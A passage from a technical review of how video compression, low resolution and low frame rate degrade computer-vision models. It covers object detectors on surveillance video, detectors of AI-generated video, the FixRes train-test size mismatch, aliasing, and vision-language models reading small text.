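| 5 | 0.187 → 0.559 | 0.098 → 0.454 | 0.265 → 0.374 | 0.0749 → 0.0599 |

Detection accuracy falls by only 0.037 between quality 95 and 50, but by 0.358 between 15 and 5. A test at mild compression is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under strong compression. Whole-image classification seems more robust than detection. Poyser and colleagues report that earlier work on image classifiers found a drop only below quality 10.

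Pose estimation loses accuracy fastest. At quality 15 the network found fewer joints but still placed those precisely, and under stronger compression it began to predict limbs that weren't there. The paper suggests that errors multiply because the network has to predict both the joints and the links between them.

Between quality 95 and quality 5, the share of pixels that segmentation labels correctly falls from 91 to 78 per cent, but large, easy areas such as road can dominate that share. Mean IoU, which gives every class equal weight, is already down by 26 per cent at quality 15, slightly more than detection's 22. Segmentation has a clear advantage only at quality 5, where it keeps 58 per cent of its original score, compared with 27 for detection and 14 for pose estimation. The paper attributes this advantage to the design of the segmentation network, but it covers only one network per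 task, so the cause could equally be the task.

The measured loss in depth accuracy also depends on which error measure is used. At quality 15, the root mean square error (shown in the table) is only 2 per cent higher than at quality 95, while the average error relative to the true distance is 30 per cent higher.

The performance gap is the drop in score when impaired input replaces good input. The generalization gap is the part that retraining on impaired pictures recovers, and it existed because the network had not been trained on such pictures. The information gap is the rest, which retraining could not close.

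| Task and JPEG quality | Performance gap | Recovered by retraining | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 15 | 0.158 | 0.102 | 0.056 |
| Pose, 15 | 0.298 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Detection, 5 | 0.516 | 0.372 | 0.144 |
| Pose, 5 | 0.613 | 0.356 | 0.257 |

At quality 15, pose estimation loses almost twice as much accuracy as detection. After retraining on compressed images, both end up about the same distance below their original scores, so most of the difference arose because the models had not been trained on such images. At quality 5, retraining recovers less of the loss for pose estimation, probably because compression has removed the detail needed to locate a wrist or an ankle.

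These figures may overstate the benefit of training on compressed pictures, because Poyser and colleagues report no network that had the same extra training on quality 95 pictures. After retraining at quality 50, the depth network had a lower error than the original network on the best pictures. Compression is unlikely to have added information about depth, so the extra training probably helped. It could also explain part of the recovery in the other tasks. For segmentation, retraining at quality 75 or 50 slightly lowered the score.

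### The sudden fall in action recognition

The fifth task was to recognise which of 101 actions a clip from the UCF101 dataset shows. The clips were compressed with H.264 at five CRF values. The network has a spatial stream, which processes single frames, and a motion stream, which processes optical flow, a map of how far each point has moved between frames. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining.

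| CRF | Spatial stream | Motion stream | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 83.5 |
| 25 | 78.8 → 78.9 | 44.9 → 39.7 | 73.6 → 71.8 |
| 30 | 78.5 → 78.6 | 37.4 → 34.3 | 72.2 → 70.6 |
| 40 | 74.6 → 75.9 | 39.0 → 9.3 | 70.9 → 67.1 |
| 50 | 44.2 → 62.5 | 15.3 → 6.7 | 41.5 → 56.2 |

Compression is likely to cause some loss of accuracy in the motion stream, because a moving hand appears to stand still when the encoder repeats an old block, and false edges at block borders can cause errors in the optical flow. But the loss isn't proportional to the strength of the compression. CRF changes the quantisation parameter roughly one for one, so raising it from 23 to 25 makes the rounding step about 1.26 times as large, and accuracy falls by 25 points. Raising it from 25 to 40 makes the step more than five times as large, but accuracy falls by only another 6 points, and it rises slightly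 between 30 and 40.

The codec alone is therefore unlikely to explain the break. A difference in how the optical flow was prepared would fit the pattern better. For example, the break would fall where it does if the flow for CRF 23 came from existing files and the flow for the other CRFs was newly calculated with different settings. The paper doesn't describe how the flow was calculated at each CRF.

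The retraining results also suggest a fault in the experiment. At CRF 40 the original motion stream reached 39.0 per cent, while the version retrained on CRF 40 video reached only 9.3 per cent. Retraining on matching video should not normally reduce accuracy that much. UCF101 consists of YouTube clips that were already compressed, and the original stream learned from them well enough to reach 70.1 per cent, which is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the motion stream can hardly learn from compressed video. Anyone who relies on optical flow should calculate it with the same code at both CRF values and repeat the comparison before choosing a camera setting based on this result.

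### Object detectors on surveillance video

O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues tested a setting closer to the example camera's in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022). They collected 50 surveillance videos from fixed, dashboard and body-worn cameras, including day and night scenes. They labelled the people, bikes and vehicles in 5,790 frames, compressed each video with H.264 at five CRF values, and ran YOLOv5, a popular detector they had trained for these three classes.

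Their score was F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). They also calculated VMAF, which estimates how good a video looks to people on a scale from 0 to 100.

| CRF | Average bitrate, Mbit/s | VMAF | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.32 | 97 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 88 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 0.34 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.19 | 67 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 0.12 | 53 | 0.76 |

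Compression up to CRF 37 cut the bitrate to about a seventh with almost no effect on detection. The slightly higher score at CRF 32 may be chance, or compression may have removed some noise. Resizing probably explains part of this robustness. The detector took images of 544 by 544 pixels, so a full-HD frame had to shrink to less than a third of its width, which averages out much of the damage. A detector that processes frames at full size could be more sensitive to compression.

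Retraining a detector on compressed images raised F1 by only about 1 per cent at CRF 47. O'Byrne and colleagues turned 22,571 photographs into short artificial clips, compressed them with randomly chosen codecs and added a frame from each to the training set. These frames made up only about 9 per cent of the new set. The original set also included surveillance-style footage, so the detector may already have been trained on compressed images. The small share of new frames and the earlier exposure to compression could explain why the gain was so much smaller than in the 2020 tests.

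An earlier surveillance study, *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (2019), seems to contradict these results. Aqqa, Mantini and Shah recorded 30 uncompressed five-minute videos in full HD with a security camera and compressed them with H.264. All four of their detectors, pretrained on COCO photographs, already lost a good deal of accuracy at CRF 29. The table shows the loss in mAP with the bitrate capped at 2 Mbit/s.

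| CRF | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 35 | 22.6% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| 41 | 33.9% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| 47 | 55.4% | 69.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

The difference probably comes mainly from the scoring. Aqqa and colleagues had no human labels and treated each detector's own output on the uncompressed video as the truth. If a detector mistakes a bush for a person in the original video and compression removes this false alarm, its score drops even though its output has improved. The percentages therefore measure how much the output changed and may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. Aqqa and colleagues also gave handbags and backpacks the same weight as people and cars, while O'Byrne and colleagues weighted each class by its number of objects.

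Later tests suggest that the loss is modest at moderate settings. In *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks*, Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv7 on footage from very wide-angle cameras. At a quantisation parameter of 30, mAP on traffic-surveillance video fell from 0.291 to 0.279 with H.264 and 0.275 with H.265. On images from moving cars, it fell from 0.381 to 0.372 with H.264 and 0.358 with H.265. In both cases, the newer H.265 produced smaller files than H.264 at the same parameter but lost more accuracy.

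A detector trained on car pictures compressed with a parameter of 30 reached 0.340 when tested on pictures compressed with a parameter of 40, compared with 0.333 for a detector trained on the originals.

In 2026, Masykuroh and colleagues compared five detectors at three levels of video quality. Accuracy levelled off at higher bitrates, while a standard measure of picture fidelity kept rising. YOLOv5 was the most robust, followed by Fast R-CNN and DETR. YOLOv8 and EfficientDet were more sensitive, so a newer version of a detector can be less robust than an older one. The ranking of model families also varies between studies, since Faster R-CNN, a close relative of Fast R-CNN, lost the most in the 2019 study. Researchers have also tested vision-language models, in one benchmark with eleven codecs. Scores in video question answering can stay flat under compression. None of these results can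 replace a test of the detector that the operator plans to use.

### Which objects and scenes fail first

Thin objects are among the first things compression removes. In the test of 50 surveillance videos, accuracy fell most for bikes, and O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that compression easily destroys their slender frames. Vehicles are larger and more solid, so they tend to keep their general shape. The arm in the block example is like the bike frames, since a two-pixel line is likely to disappear once its contrast is low.

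Small objects follow the same pattern. At CRF 22, 90 per cent of the people that YOLOv5 missed were smaller than about 112 pixels, apparently measured along the diagonal of the box after resizing. At CRF 47, the figure was 166 pixels. The person in the example camera's picture would be 12 pixels tall after the same resizing, well within the range of sizes that the detector missed even at the best quality.

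At high CRF values, accuracy was worst in dark scenes and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, and it also fell for fast-moving objects. Sakthi and colleagues found a larger loss towards the edges of wide-angle pictures. Training on H.265 pictures with a parameter of 30 lowered mAP by 0.014 near the edges and by 0.006 in the centre.

A detector's most common failure on compressed video is missing an object. Aqqa and colleagues broke down the errors of YOLOv3 at CRF 47, where its mAP was 0.446. Correcting the position of every box would have raised this only to 0.456, and also removing every class error and false alarm would have raised it to 0.511. Almost all the remaining loss came from objects that the detector missed or marked with too little confidence. An operator who checks only the alarms a system raises will not notice these errors.

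Tests at a constant CRF can also understate the risk at night. The example camera has a fixed bitrate, so it has to round more coarsely in noisy, dark scenes, where contrast is lowest. The bitrate caps in the 2019 study give some idea of this effect. At CRF 29, lowering the cap from 2 to 1 Mbit/s increased the loss from 17.9 to 23.0 per cent for YOLOv3 and from 31.5 to 38.7 per cent for Faster R-CNN. At CRF 47 it made almost no difference, presumably because the video was already below both caps.

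### Detectors of AI-generated video

A person detector can work from an outline, but a detector of AI-generated video often has to use much weaker signs, such as slight irregularities in texture or in how brightness changes from frame to frame. Suppose a video generator had left a ripple in the block from earlier, with alternate columns two levels lighter and two levels darker. At JPEG quality 75, every number that describes this ripple rounds to zero, so compression removes the evidence while leaving the arm looking practically unchanged.

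Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *CAM-VFD*, tested two such detectors on H.264 videos generated by CogVideo and SVD. Their own detector, also called CAM-VFD, looks for contradictions between a video's appearance and its motion and depth. The other, DeMamba, is an earlier detector. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Videos | Detector | Before re-encoding | CRF 18 | CRF 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
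| CogVideo | DeMamba | 97.6 | 96.1 | 80.2 |
| CogVideo | CAM-VFD | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.6 |
| SVD | DeMamba | 84.3 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
| SVD | CAM-VFD | 90.2 | 89.8 | 83.9 |

CRF 32 did not harm detection of people and vehicles in the surveillance test, but here it lowered DeMamba's score by 15 to 17 points and CAM-VFD's by 6 to 8. If real and generated videos are equally common in the test, guessing would score 50 per cent, so DeMamba's 69.0 on SVD is a poor result. At CRF 28, DeMamba lost 6.5 points on SVD and CAM-VFD lost 1.8. CAM-VFD relies partly on motion, so its small loss is another reason to doubt that CRF 25 necessarily ruins motion analysis. The comparison between the two detectors needs some caution because the developers of one of them ran it.

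Moderate compression hardly affected another detector. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuild each video with a neural network and look for patterns in the differences between the original and the copy. They report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random generated video a higher score than a random real one. On the FakeParts dataset, AUC was 0.974 without re-encoding and 0.970 at CRF 28. On a second dataset, with highly realistic videos from recent generators, AUC fell gradually but stayed above 0.92. CRF 28 was the strongest setting tested, so the results don't show whether this detector would also perform well at CRF 32, where the other two detectors' performance fell most.

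Compression can also lower a detector's accuracy without changing its AUC. Suppose a detector gives two real videos scores of 0.2 and 0.3 and two generated ones 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it gets all four right. After compression, the scores might be 0.1 and 0.2 for the real videos and 0.4 and 0.6 for the generated ones. Both generated videos still score higher than both real ones, so AUC stays at 1, but the detector now misses the generated video that scored 0.4. A tester should therefore measure accuracy at the threshold the system will use.

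Signs that a video was generated may survive compression better if they extend over several frames than if they lie in fine texture. In *D3*, Zheng, Suo and colleagues (2025) turn each frame into a list of numbers, measure the distance between consecutive frames and look at how much that distance changes. It fluctuates more in real videos than in generated ones. The method reached a mean average precision of 0.985 on the GenVideo collection, using frames stored as JPEG and shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, so it doesn't depend on the finest detail. Zheng and colleagues also claim that it is highly robust to later processing of the video. Strong video compression could still be a problem, because an encoder that repeats old blocks makes real motion look smoother too.

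A detector can also learn to recognise the compression instead of the content, like the model that recognised the old recorder instead of the intruders. This can happen if the real videos in a collection come from YouTube and the generated ones come straight from the generator. Jiang and colleagues guarded against this in their robustness test by applying the same compression to both groups. The generated videos an operator has to catch may have been uploaded to a platform and re-encoded like the real ones, so the test set should include copies of both kinds downloaded from that platform.

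## What low resolution does to recognition

Low resolution reduces a model's accuracy by removing detail and by making objects appear smaller than they were in training. Resizing or retraining can often correct the difference in size, but neither can restore the lost detail.

### Three meanings of resolution

"Resolution" can mean three things. Pixel density is the number of pixels per metre of the scene, and it depends on the sensor, the lens and the distance. Input size is the width and height of the image the network receives, and the software sets it. Resolved detail is the finest pattern still visible after blur, compression and resizing.

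Enlarging a picture, as was done with the thumbnails in some training sets, adds pixels but no detail. The calculated pixel density rises anyway, so a tester should calculate it at the smallest size the picture had on its way to the model.

A printed chart of black and white stripes shows how much detail a camera resolves. At 24 pixels per metre, each pixel of the example camera covers about 4 cm, so narrower stripes can't appear separately. If the stripes are distinct only when they are at least 8 cm wide, blur or compression has halved the useful resolution, even though the file has 1920 by 1080 pixels.

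### The example camera in pixels

At a distance of 40 m, the example camera's frame covers a width of 80 m with 1920 pixels. Many detectors then shrink the frame, often to 640 pixels wide, which cuts the pixel density to a third.

| | Full frame, 1920 pixels wide | Shrunk to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per metre | 24 | 8 |
| Person, 1.7 m tall | 41 | 14 |
| Shoulders, 0.5 m wide | 12 | 4 |
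| Face, 0.15 m wide | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Number-plate character, 8 cm tall | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The original vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In the full frame, the person is between two and three patches tall and less than one patch wide. In the shrunken frame, the whole person can fit into a single patch. That patch can still represent the person, but the person fills only about a fifth of it and the wall behind fills the rest.

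Security installers plan with pixel densities too. Their main guide is the international standard IEC 62676-4, which got a new edition in October 2025. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera maker Axis Communications, lists the new edition's seven levels of detail: overview, outline, discern, perceive, characterize, validate and scrutinize. The 2014 edition used different levels, with 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 125 to recognise someone familiar and 250 to identify a stranger. The example camera would have narrowly missed the figure for detection. The new levels don't correspond one to one with the old ones, so an installer should take the current figures from the standard itself.

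Axis Communications points out that the levels apply to pictures that human operators interpret. A model may need more or fewer pixels than a person does. *How low can you go* (2020) describes a detector trained to count people in meeting rooms from a ceiling camera. It still worked when the picture was shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels, too small for humans to recognise anyone. Identifying a person takes far more detail than finding one in an indoor scene. According to *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), the standard for identity photographs requires at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Since human eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, that is roughly 1,400 pixels per metre, or 60 times the density of the example camera at 40 m.

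### Objects that look smaller than in training

A convolutional network, the older and still common type of vision model, doesn't automatically respond to a small horse as it does to a large one, so it has to learn both from examples. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed that the usual way of training image classifiers makes objects appear at different sizes in training and testing, even when the pictures have the same number of pixels. Their proposed fix became known as FixRes.

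The cause is a standard data augmentation. During training, the software crops a random rectangle from each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels and crops the central 224 by 224 pixels. The random rectangles are usually much smaller than the photograph, so the software enlarges their contents more than in testing.

Take an object 100 pixels wide in a photograph of 500 by 500. In testing, it shrinks to 100 × 256 ÷ 500, or 51 pixels. If a training crop is 250 pixels wide and contains the whole object, the object becomes 100 × 224 ÷ 250, or 90 pixels wide. For a square photograph and a square crop, the general formula is:

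size in testing ÷ size in training = σ × (256 ÷ 224)

σ is the width of the random crop divided by the width of the photograph. In this case it is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.57. The standard settings let σ vary from 0.28 to 1. At 0.28, an object looks a third as large in testing as in training. The software draws the crop's area at random rather than its width, which makes large crops more common, so σ averages about 0.71 and the ratio about 0.80.

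If this explanation is right, slightly larger test pictures should help, because they make the objects larger again. Touvron and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels and tested it on the same photographs at eight sizes. The middle column below shows their ratio of 0.80 multiplied by the change in picture size.

| Test size in pixels | Average object size relative to training | Accuracy |
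|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.23 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 0.46 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 0.80 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 0.91 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 1.03 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 1.14 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 1.37 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 1.60 | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects appear about as large as they did in training. Images at 448 pixels contain the most detail, but the network hasn't been adapted to that resolution and is less accurate than at 224.

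Lowering the resolution changes the size of objects in the picture, and it also gives the final classifier features distributed differently from those it was trained on. The last layers of ResNet-50 divide the picture into a grid, compute 2,048 features in each cell and average each feature over all the cells. A picture of 224 pixels gives a grid of 7 by 7, or 49 cells, but one of 64 pixels gives only 2 by 2. If a feature appears in one cell out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that it appears in no cell is 0.9 to the power of 49, or 0.6 per cent, in the large grid, and 0.9 to the power of 4, or 66 per cent, in the small one. Averages over four cells also vary more widely than averages over 49. In the real network, shrinking the picture from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages equal to zero from 0.5 to 29.8 per cent, and the share above 2 from 1.2 to 11.9 per cent.

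The remedy needs little retraining. Touvron and colleagues retrained only the classifier and the last normalisation layer, which adjusts the range of the network's internal values, on training pictures prepared at the test size. Accuracy then peaked at 79.0 per cent, at a test size of 384 pixels instead of 288. Retraining the classifier alone gave 78.9 per cent. A network trained at 128 pixels and adjusted in this way for 224 reached 77.1 per cent, about the same as one trained at 224 from the start. Training took 124.1 hours on one graphics processor instead of 133.9. The saving was much larger for a test size of 384 pixels, where training took 151.5 hours instead of 348.5.

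ResNet-50 is an old network, and newer detectors often train on objects of many sizes. But random crops are still common, and they are a poor fit for surveillance because they enlarge objects in training, while a distant camera makes them small.

The drop to 29.4 per cent at 64 pixels reflects both effects of low resolution, the loss of detail and the smaller size of objects in the picture. An operator can partly separate the two effects by enlarging the small pictures to the size used in training. Enlarging adds no detail, so any accuracy it recovers was lost to the change in size.

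Even when a network sees pictures at the size it was trained on, a sharper picture doesn't always give the better answer. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of five picture sizes. The 192-pixel network was right and the 96-pixel network wrong on 12.5 per cent of the test pictures, while the reverse was true on 5.2 per cent. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since two networks trained at the same size would also disagree on some pictures.

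### False patterns from shrinking

Shrinking a picture can create patterns that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. A regular pattern needs at least two pixels for each repeat, one for its light part and one for its dark part. If the software shrinks a picture by skipping pixels, a pattern too fine for the new size can turn into a coarser one.

Suppose the example camera films a fence whose bars repeat every 17 cm, or 4 pixels. Each bar is two pixels wide with a brightness of 60, and the gaps have a brightness of 180. Shrinking the frame from 1920 to 640 pixels leaves one pixel for every three:

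| Version | Brightness along one row |
|---|---|
| Full frame | 60 60 180 180 60 60 180 180 60 60 180 180 |
| Every third pixel kept | 60 180 180 60 |
| Average of every three pixels | 100 100 140 140 |

The shrunken row also repeats every 4 pixels, but these now represent 12 pixels of the original, so the bars of the fence appear half a metre apart in the model's input. Averaging reduces the contrast of this false pattern from 120 to 40 but doesn't remove it. Stronger smoothing before shrinking would remove more of it, but would also soften real edges. Plain bilinear resizing doesn't help, because at exactly a third of the size each new pixel lies on the centre of an old one and copies it.

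Thin objects can also disappear. The person's arm is two pixels wide, so if the software keeps every third column, it misses the arm in one position out of three, and the arm flickers in and out of the picture as the person walks past. With averaging, the arm is always visible, but fainter. Aliasing probably caused part of ResNet-50's accuracy loss with nearest-neighbour resizing in *SysNoise*.

### Shrunken pictures are not the same as distant ones

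Researchers usually study low resolution by shrinking high-resolution pictures, because this lets them reuse the labels. In *Estimates of maize plant density from UAV RGB images*, Velumani, Lopez-Lozano and colleagues (2021) tested whether results from shrunken pictures carry over to pictures taken from further away. They wanted to count young maize plants from a drone. Flying higher covers a field faster, but each plant gets fewer pixels.

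The researchers trained the detector Faster R-CNN on 19,841 plants from six sites in western France and tested it on 3,256 plants from two other sites. A drone photographed the two test sites from 16 to 20 m and again, on the same day, from 30 to 40 m, so the near and far pictures show the same plants. A pixel covered about 0.3 cm of ground in the near pictures and 0.65 cm in the far ones. The researchers also made artificial low-resolution pictures by blurring the near ones and halving their width and height. They added the blur because ordinary shrinking made the pictures sharper than the real far ones.

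The scores are average precision with an IoU threshold of 0.25, which is lenient.

| Training pictures | Tested on near | Tested on shrunken near | Tested on far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.95 | – | 0.64 |
| Shrunken near | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Shrinking pictures to half the resolution lowered the prepared detector's score from 0.95 to 0.90, but on real far pictures it scored 0.81. A test on shrunken pictures alone would therefore understate the loss. The detector trained on both kinds of near picture had the highest scores in the first two columns, but it did worse on far pictures than the one trained only on shrunken pictures. The detector trained on both kinds scored 0.19 higher on shrunken pictures than on real far ones.

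Some of the loss on far pictures was due to plant size. When the researchers enlarged these pictures to the scale of the near ones, the detector trained on near pictures improved from 0.64 to 0.77 without retraining. With the opposite mismatch, the detector trained on shrunken pictures often split a large plant into several, finding two on average for each plant that covered more than 4,000 pixels.

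The rest of the loss seems to come from the quality of the far pictures. Velumani and colleagues report that these pictures had less texture, and that the colour of some leaves was hard to tell from the soil. They suspect the camera settings and the JPEG format. JPEG would fit, because shrinking a near picture after compression averages out some of the encoder's errors. In a far picture, the plants are already small when the encoder compresses them, so its errors stay at full strength.

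The artificial pictures also didn't exactly match the scale of the far ones. At the Selommes site, plants covered about 156 pixels on average in the far pictures, while halving the near pictures would give about 223. But size alone can't explain the difference, because at the other site, Tartas, the plants were larger in the far pictures than in the shrunken ones (437 pixels against about 334), and the far pictures still had little texture.

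The study covers one detector and two test fields, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. It also didn't train a detector on real far pictures, because the plants in them were hard to label and the researchers needed both far flights for testing. Such training might recover part of the remaining loss. The example camera's ability to detect distant people should be tested on real footage of them. Shrinking a recording of someone at 40 m gives the right number of pixels for someone at 80 m, but it leaves out the haze, the focus error and the codec's treatment of a figure only 20 pixels tall.

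### How vision-language models handle picture size

Vision-language models handle large pictures in different ways. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL process a picture at its original size. InternVL2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and MiniCPM-o 2.6 cut it into fixed-size tiles, and tiled models typically add a thumbnail of the whole picture. Older designs shrink every picture to one fixed size.

With tiling, the model sees the example camera's person twice, once in the tiles and once in the thumbnail. If the software fits the frame into four by two tiles of 448 pixels each, the person is about 34 pixels tall in a tile and 17 in a square thumbnail of the same size. The border between two tiles may also cut the person in half. The thumbnail helps with questions about the whole scene, but little with small details. *VTCBench* suggests that thumbnails waste tokens on pages of dense text, because the text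 is illegible at that size, and that this contributes to InternVL3.5's poor results. It suggests the same may be true of GPT-5, whose internal design isn't public.

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how picture size affects eight models. They took 1,200 questions from 13 existing benchmarks, using only pictures more than 1,344 pixels wide and high. They excluded questions that two strong models could both answer without the picture. They shrank every picture to 12 sizes, with the longer side between 112 and 1,344 pixels, which gave 14,400 test items. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the differences in score between sizes are more useful now than the scores themselves.

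| Model | Input method | 112 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,344 pixels | Rise from 112 to 1,344 | Sum of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | 0.420 | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 0.423 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.144 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Own size | 0.362 | 0.532 | 0.599 | 0.237 | 0.299 |
| Kimi-VL | Own size | 0.369 | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.204 | 0.226 |
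| LLaVA-OneVision | Tiles | 0.420 | 0.515 | 0.538 | 0.118 | 0.159 |
| InternVL2.5 | Tiles | 0.403 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Tiles | 0.363 | 0.503 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Fixed size | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.071 | 0.109 |

The last column shows the study's main measure of instability, which adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, counting drops and rises alike. Li and colleagues conclude that models that process pictures at their original size are more accurate but less robust than models that split them into tiles.

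That conclusion is only partly convincing. A model that makes good use of extra pixels gets a high instability score even if its accuracy never drops. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improves or holds steady at every step, so its score of 0.222 comes entirely from improvement. Subtracting the rise in accuracy from the score gives a better measure of erratic behaviour. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL is still the least stable, at 0.062, but Kimi-VL, at 0.022, is steadier than the tiled LLaVA-OneVision, at 0.041. MiniCPM-o 2.6 also does as badly at 112 pixels as the two models without tiles. Five open models are too few to separate the effect of the input method from that of the training data.

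The effect of resolution depended more on the type of question than on the type of model. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each of six kinds of task. For questions about the general content of a picture, the line rises from 0.72 at 112 pixels to 0.74 at 1,344. For reading text, it rises from 0.30 to 0.76. The measured reading scores rise mostly at the lower resolutions, once the letters are large enough, and then level off. Scores on the other four kinds of task, including fine-grained perception and mathematics, improved only slightly and fluctuated a lot.

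A good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a model can recognize a person 14 pixels tall, because such benchmarks can hide a serious loss of detail. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) classes tests of text, charts and documents, such as DocVQA and ChartQA, as sensitive to resolution, and tests of general understanding, such as MMBench and POPE, as relatively robust. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* found that shrinking the images beat many advanced methods of reducing visual tokens on several popular benchmarks. It attributes this to the many benchmark questions that don't test the detail those methods might lose.

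Small pictures also produce fewer tokens, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Li and colleagues added blank borders to small pictures, which increased the number of tokens but added no detail. Accuracy on 448-pixel pictures rose from 0.532 to 0.553 when borders enlarged them to 896 pixels, then fell to 0.525 at 1,344 pixels. For 224-pixel pictures, the best gain was 0.008, or about ten questions in 1,200, which could easily be chance. Real detail helped far more, with accuracy 0.087 higher on genuine 448-pixel pictures than on genuine 224-pixel ones. Super-resolution, which uses a neural network to estimate the missing detail, recovered about a third of that difference.

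Fine-tuning a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions at mixed picture sizes raised its average accuracy from 0.486 to 0.508, but the sum of changes fell only from 0.224 to 0.220. The model seems to have become better at spatial questions rather than less sensitive to picture size.

### Reading small text

Text is a useful test of resolution because the experimenter can set the exact height of the letters and check every answer. The results also matter in practice, because some developers now turn long documents into images to save tokens, which works only if the model can read small print.

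*Fico* (Tu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as FiCo-Bench, tested 13 general vision-language models and 3 models specialised in reading text. Documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens were turned into images, in seven versions that differ in image quality and in how densely the text fills the page. The models had to transcribe the text, find one fact in it, or answer questions about it.

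Performance fell sharply when the text became denser or the resolution lower. Question answering held up better than the other tasks, which Tu and colleagues attribute to fine details being lost before the general meaning. A reader can often follow a sentence without being able to transcribe an illegible word in it. Success at one task was a poor guide to success at the others, so a tester who needs a camera system to read serial numbers should test it on serial numbers. A good result on questions about a document is weak evidence that the system can read them.

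Shi (2026) separated input size from detail more cleanly in *VLMs Read Aloud*. Shi paired each of 300 questions with a picture of only the text needed to answer it, with letters 6 pixels tall, and then enlarged each picture to make the letters 9, 15 and 24 pixels tall. All versions contain the same information, so any difference in performance must come from how the model handles the larger picture.

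On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from ordinary text, its transcript of the picture contained the correct answer 49 per cent of the time with 9-pixel letters and 86 per cent with 15-pixel letters. When the model answered directly from the picture, it got only 64 per cent right with 15-pixel letters and needed 24-pixel letters to reach 81 per cent. The picture with 24-pixel letters takes 2.6 times as many tokens as the one with 15-pixel letters. Having the model transcribe the 15-pixel picture and then answer from its own transcript used less compute and worked almost as well, with 79 per cent right.

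Enlarging a picture can thus raise accuracy without adding detail, because it makes the letters large enough relative to the model's patches for the model to use the detail already there. Lin and colleagues' tests of token layout also suggest this.

In Shi's experiment, answering a question required more pixels than transcribing the text. This seems to contradict the results of Tu and colleagues, but the two experiments probably measure different things. Shi counted a transcript as successful if it contained the one correct answer, and each question depended on exactly that answer. A benchmark that scores transcripts of whole pages sets a higher standard for transcription, and some of its questions may require only the gist of the text.

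Increasing the size of Qwen3-VL from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of answers it could transcribe at 15 pixels from 62 to 88 per cent. But on the questions whose answers it could transcribe, the model still did 11 to 14 points worse from the picture than from its own transcript. Models that reason in words before answering had little or no such gap, apparently because they quote the text to themselves first. On a smaller set of 90 questions, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and absent for Gemini 4, so it may have largely disappeared in current frontier models.

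In the example camera's image, 25 cm letters at 40 m, such as the name on the side of a van, are 6 pixels tall. Cropping the van from the full frame and enlarging it might let a model read the name. Shi's letters were computer-generated and sharp, though, and blurred or compressed ones would need to be larger. The characters on the van's number plate are only 2 pixels tall, too few to tell most letters apart at any enlargement.

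## What a low frame rate hides

A low frame rate hides what happens between two frames. Short events can disappear, repeated motion can look slower or reversed, and a tracker may fail to link a person in one frame to the same person in the next. Video language models usually do better with more frames, but in several recent tests the gain stopped at about five frames per second. Many models still answered wrongly even when the frames showed all the necessary information.

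### Frame rate, delay and dropped frames

The camera's frame rate only sets an upper limit on how many frames per second the model can sample. If the model samples one frame per second, raising the example camera's rate from 30 to 60 frames per second would not help it, and at a fixed 4 Mbit/s the higher rate would leave fewer bits for each frame.

Delay is the time between an event and the model's answer. A system can process all 30 frames per second and still be two seconds late because of buffering in the network. Slow sampling also adds delay. At one frame per second, the next sample comes an average of half a second after a person walks into view.

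Dropped frames leave irregular gaps. The example camera sends 1,800 frames a minute. If the network loses 90 of them one at a time, no gap is longer than 67 milliseconds and the video misses almost nothing. If it loses 90 in a row, three seconds are missing. The average is 28.5 frames per second in both cases, so an operator also has to check the longest gap.

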